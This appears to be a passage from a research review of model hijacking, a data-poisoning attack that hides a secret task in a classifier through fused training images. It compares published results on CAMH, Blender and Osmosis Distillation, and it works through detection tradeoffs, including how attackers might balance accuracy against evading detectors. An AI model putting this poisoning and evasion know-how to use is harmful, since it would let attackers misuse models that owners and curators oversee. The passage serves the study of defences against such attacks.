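In the 2022 attacks, the number of fused images needed depended on the hidden task. Salem and colleagues tried 10,000 to 40,000 in CIFAR-10. For MNIST, 10,000 worked as well as 40,000, but for CelebA, halving the number to 20,000 lowered the attack's success by about 10 points. Utility rose slightly, but the rise is only 1.6 standard errors and could be chance.

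The number of fused images seems to matter more than their share of the training set. Zhang and colleagues' 5,000 fused images made up 8% of the combined set for MNIST, 9% for CIFAR-10 and 50% for STL-10, but the success rate for Sogou was almost the same in all three. If share were important, the rate for STL-10 should have differed noticeably, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

The argument behind the square root law also applies to a collection of images, which would make large training sets safer for an attacker. If *k* of *n* images are fused, the relative entropy of the whole set is roughly proportional to *n* × (*k*/*n*)², or *k*²/*n*, as long as *k*/*n* is small. Halving *k* cuts the relative entropy to about a quarter. Keeping *k* at 5,000 and moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images, cuts it to about one twenty-second.

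False alarms would also become a bigger problem in a larger training set. A detector with a 1% false positive rate might be right in 91% of its alarms on the Yelp attack in CIFAR-10. With the same 5,000 fused images in ImageNet, it would be right in only 29%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the amount of poisoned data could be negligible in a set of that size. They did not test this, and a network trained on 1.2 million photographs might need more fused images to learn the hidden task.

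The *k*²/*n* rule assumes that the images are independent, but fused images that share a container are not. Fifty near-copies of one dog photograph under five labels are just as suspicious among 1.2 million photographs as among 50,000. Using fewer fused images weakens this clue because each container is repeated less often. With 100 containers, 10,000 fused images give 100 near-copies of each container, and 2,500 give 25.

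### More classes than labels

A model that returns only its top label reveals at most log₂(n) bits per query, where n is the number of labels. For ten labels, the limit is 3.3 bits. Distinguishing 43 kinds of traffic sign in a hidden task takes 5.4 bits, so the attacker must send more than one query or, as in CAMH, read the full list of output scores.

Salem and colleagues proposed a scheme that uses two queries:

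1. The attacker sorts the hidden classes into groups, with fewer groups than the model has labels.
2. Each group gets its own trigger, a coloured square in the corner of the image.
3. Some of the fused images in the training set have no trigger, and their labels stand for the group. Others have their group's trigger, and their labels stand for the class.
4. To classify a new input, the attacker sends its fused image without a trigger, learns the group, adds that group's trigger and sends the image again.

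The two-step scheme was tested with MNIST hidden in CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so the scheme wasn't needed, and the test doesn't show how well it would work with 43 classes. Utility hardly changed, but the attack success rate fell from 99% to below 30%. The attack succeeds only when both steps give the right answer, so if the steps are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each was right less than 55% of the time.

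The scheme would probably also be easier to detect, although Salem and colleagues measured only ASR and utility. Fused images normally have no common trigger, but this scheme adds one for each group. Each hidden input also produces two queries that are identical except for a coloured square, so an owner could find them by searching for near-copies.

Some published results seem to break the limit on classes. Salem and colleagues' CelebA model has eight classes, which can stand for at most eight of the ten MNIST digits, so the success rate shouldn't exceed about 80%, but they report 99.5%. They may have left out two digits or given the network ten outputs. Shi and colleagues hide Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, in a CIFAR-100 model with 100 labels. They call this a 100-class task, so they presumably used half the classes.

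The number of classes is also a poor guide to how hard a task is to hide. Zhang and colleagues used a Blender they had trained on Yelp and Sogou to hide CoLA, which has only two classes (acceptable and unacceptable English sentences). The success rate was 80%, well below the 94% for Sogou's five topics. Judging grammar is harder than recognising that an article is about sport, and the Blender had not been trained on CoLA.

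### Hidden data that resembles the original data

Salem and colleagues found it harder to hide faces (CelebA) than digits (MNIST) in a photograph classifier (CIFAR-10). They attribute this to faces being more complex than digits and to CelebA being more similar than MNIST to CIFAR-10. Their experiments change both factors at once, so the results can't show which matters.

Shi and colleagues found no such penalty. They hid unrelated data (SVHN house numbers) in a CIFAR-10 model and related data (CIFAR-10) in a CIFAR-100 model. The success rate was above 97% in both cases and slightly higher for the related pair. They attribute the difference to similarity, but the two cases also differ in the hidden task and the number of labels, so this comparison is at least as confounded as the one from 2022.

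Similarity between the hidden and original tasks could make detection harder or easier. An attacker who hides one set of everyday photographs in another has little need to disguise them, since they would already resemble the rest of the training set. But if similarity weakens the hidden task, the attacker may use the Adverse Chameleon loss, whose effect on the features might make the images easier to detect. Neither group ran a detector on both a similar and a dissimilar pair of datasets.

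### Fewer images and more patches in distilled sets

In Osmosis Distillation, the attacker also chooses how many images to supply. Shi and colleagues tested 1, 10, 25 and 50 per class. With 50, the success rate for ten-class tasks was above 96%, which by Fano's inequality means at least 3.0 bits per image. With 25, the success rate was above 84%, or at least 2.2 bits per image, and utility also fell.

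In this attack, the same images teach both tasks, so an attacker who uses fewer of them weakens both. An owner might notice the drop in the original task's performance. In the other attacks, using fewer fused images leaves the clean ones in place, so the original task doesn't suffer.

The 100-class tasks had a success rate of about 65% with 50 images per class, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the limits of current distillation methods. The attacker supplies 5,000 images in this case, the same number as in the Yelp attack and ten times as many as in the ten-class attack, so a curator has more to inspect.

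Shi and colleagues also varied the number of patches in each image, using 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Four gave the best utility and the best success rate. One patch held too little information for either task, and more than four broke the picture into fragments. With 25 patches in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each patch is about 44 pixels wide, and they describe the model's utility as close to collapse.

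The attacker therefore has little reason to use anything but a two-by-two collage. When Shi and colleagues changed the number of images or patches, they measured only attack success rate (ASR) and utility.

### Room in the network

Zhang and colleagues suspected that hijacking works because networks have more capacity than their original task needs. To test this, they attacked a multilayer perceptron, a simple network, which reached a utility of only 53%. They reasoned that a network performing so poorly has no spare capacity, so the hidden task should fail. To their surprise, the attack still worked well, and they concluded that low-capacity models are vulnerable too.

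The experiment is a weak test of their idea, because low accuracy doesn't mean a network has no spare capacity. MLPs do badly on photographs mainly because they treat every pixel position separately and have to learn what an object looks like in each place. An MLP can have millions of weights and still score 53%. A better test would shrink one type of network step by step, for example by repeatedly halving the channels in a ResNet-18, and check when performance on the hidden or original task starts to drop.

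A rough calculation suggests that a network's capacity rarely limits the hidden task. Memorising the labels of all 5,000 fused images in the Yelp attack would take about 12,000 bits, at 2.3 bits each. The labels of the 40,000 fused images in the 2022 MNIST attack would take about 133,000 bits, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights.

Other results point the same way. Salem and colleagues reused their Camouflagers on a CIFAR-100 model, which has to learn ten times as many classes as a CIFAR-10 model. The success rate was 99.5% for MNIST and 76.3% for CelebA, no worse than on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same distilled set, with MNIST hidden in CIFAR-10:

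| Victim network | Utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.8% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.7% | 97.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.4% | 97.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 63.9% | 95.5% |

ConvNeXt-T has at least five times as many weights as MobileNetV3, but its success rate is only 1.6 points higher. ResNet-18 did best, perhaps because the attacker had used a ResNet-18 to prepare the images.

Choosing a smaller network is not a proven defence. If capacity were scarce, a hidden task would displace part of the original one and the owner would see utility fall, but these results give little reason to expect that. The tests measured only ASR and utility, so they don't show whether hijacking a small network leaves other signs, such as unusual features or unstable answers.

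### The missing curve

None of the experiments that changed the size of a hijacking task ran a detector on the images. The obvious way to fill the gap is to put a weight λ on the visual loss:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{visual}} + L_{\text{semantic}}$$

For each value of λ, a researcher would train a Blender, make 5,000 fused images from the same reviews and containers, train the victim, and measure the attack success rate on new reviews. They would then train a detector on other fused images from the same Blender and measure its AUC. Each λ gives one point on a graph of AUC against attack success rate.

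At one end of the curve for the Yelp task, λ is zero and nothing makes the fused images look like photographs, so the AUC should be close to 1 and the success rate close to its ceiling of 69%. At the other end, λ is very large and each fused image is nearly a copy of its container, so the success rate falls to 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. The AUC should then fall towards 0.5, unless the decoder leaves a texture on every image it produces.

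The part in between would show how much accuracy the attacker must give up to avoid detection. If the AUC were already down to 0.6 at a success rate of 60%, an attacker could evade the detector by giving up a few points of accuracy. If it stayed near 1 until the success rate fell close to 20%, no useful version of this attack would get past the detector. Theory can't settle this, because perfectly secure steganography exists, so a high success rate doesn't have to come with a high AUC.

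A test set of 1,000 fused and 1,000 clean images would be enough, because the standard error of an AUC near 0.6 would be about 0.013. Testing five values of λ with three random starts each would mean training 15 Blenders, which would probably take more compute than any other step.

Salem and colleagues suggested a heavier visual loss but did not test it, and Shi and colleagues report no results for different weights. In one 2022 test, Salem and colleagues unintentionally changed the balance between the losses by replacing absolute differences with squared ones. The success rate fell from 73.7% to 63.2% for CelebA and rose from 99% to 99.5% for MNIST. Salem and colleagues did not report whether the images looked any better.

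Each Blender would also need to train for the full 200 or so epochs, because stopping early would leave its disguise worse than it could be at the same success rate.

The researcher could then repeat the experiment with different numbers of fused images. A victim model probably needs more examples to learn a fainter signal, so an attacker may have to choose between a few obvious images and many clean-looking ones. The best choice would depend on the defence. Many clean-looking images help against an owner who scans queries, but they give a curator more wrong labels and near-copies to find.
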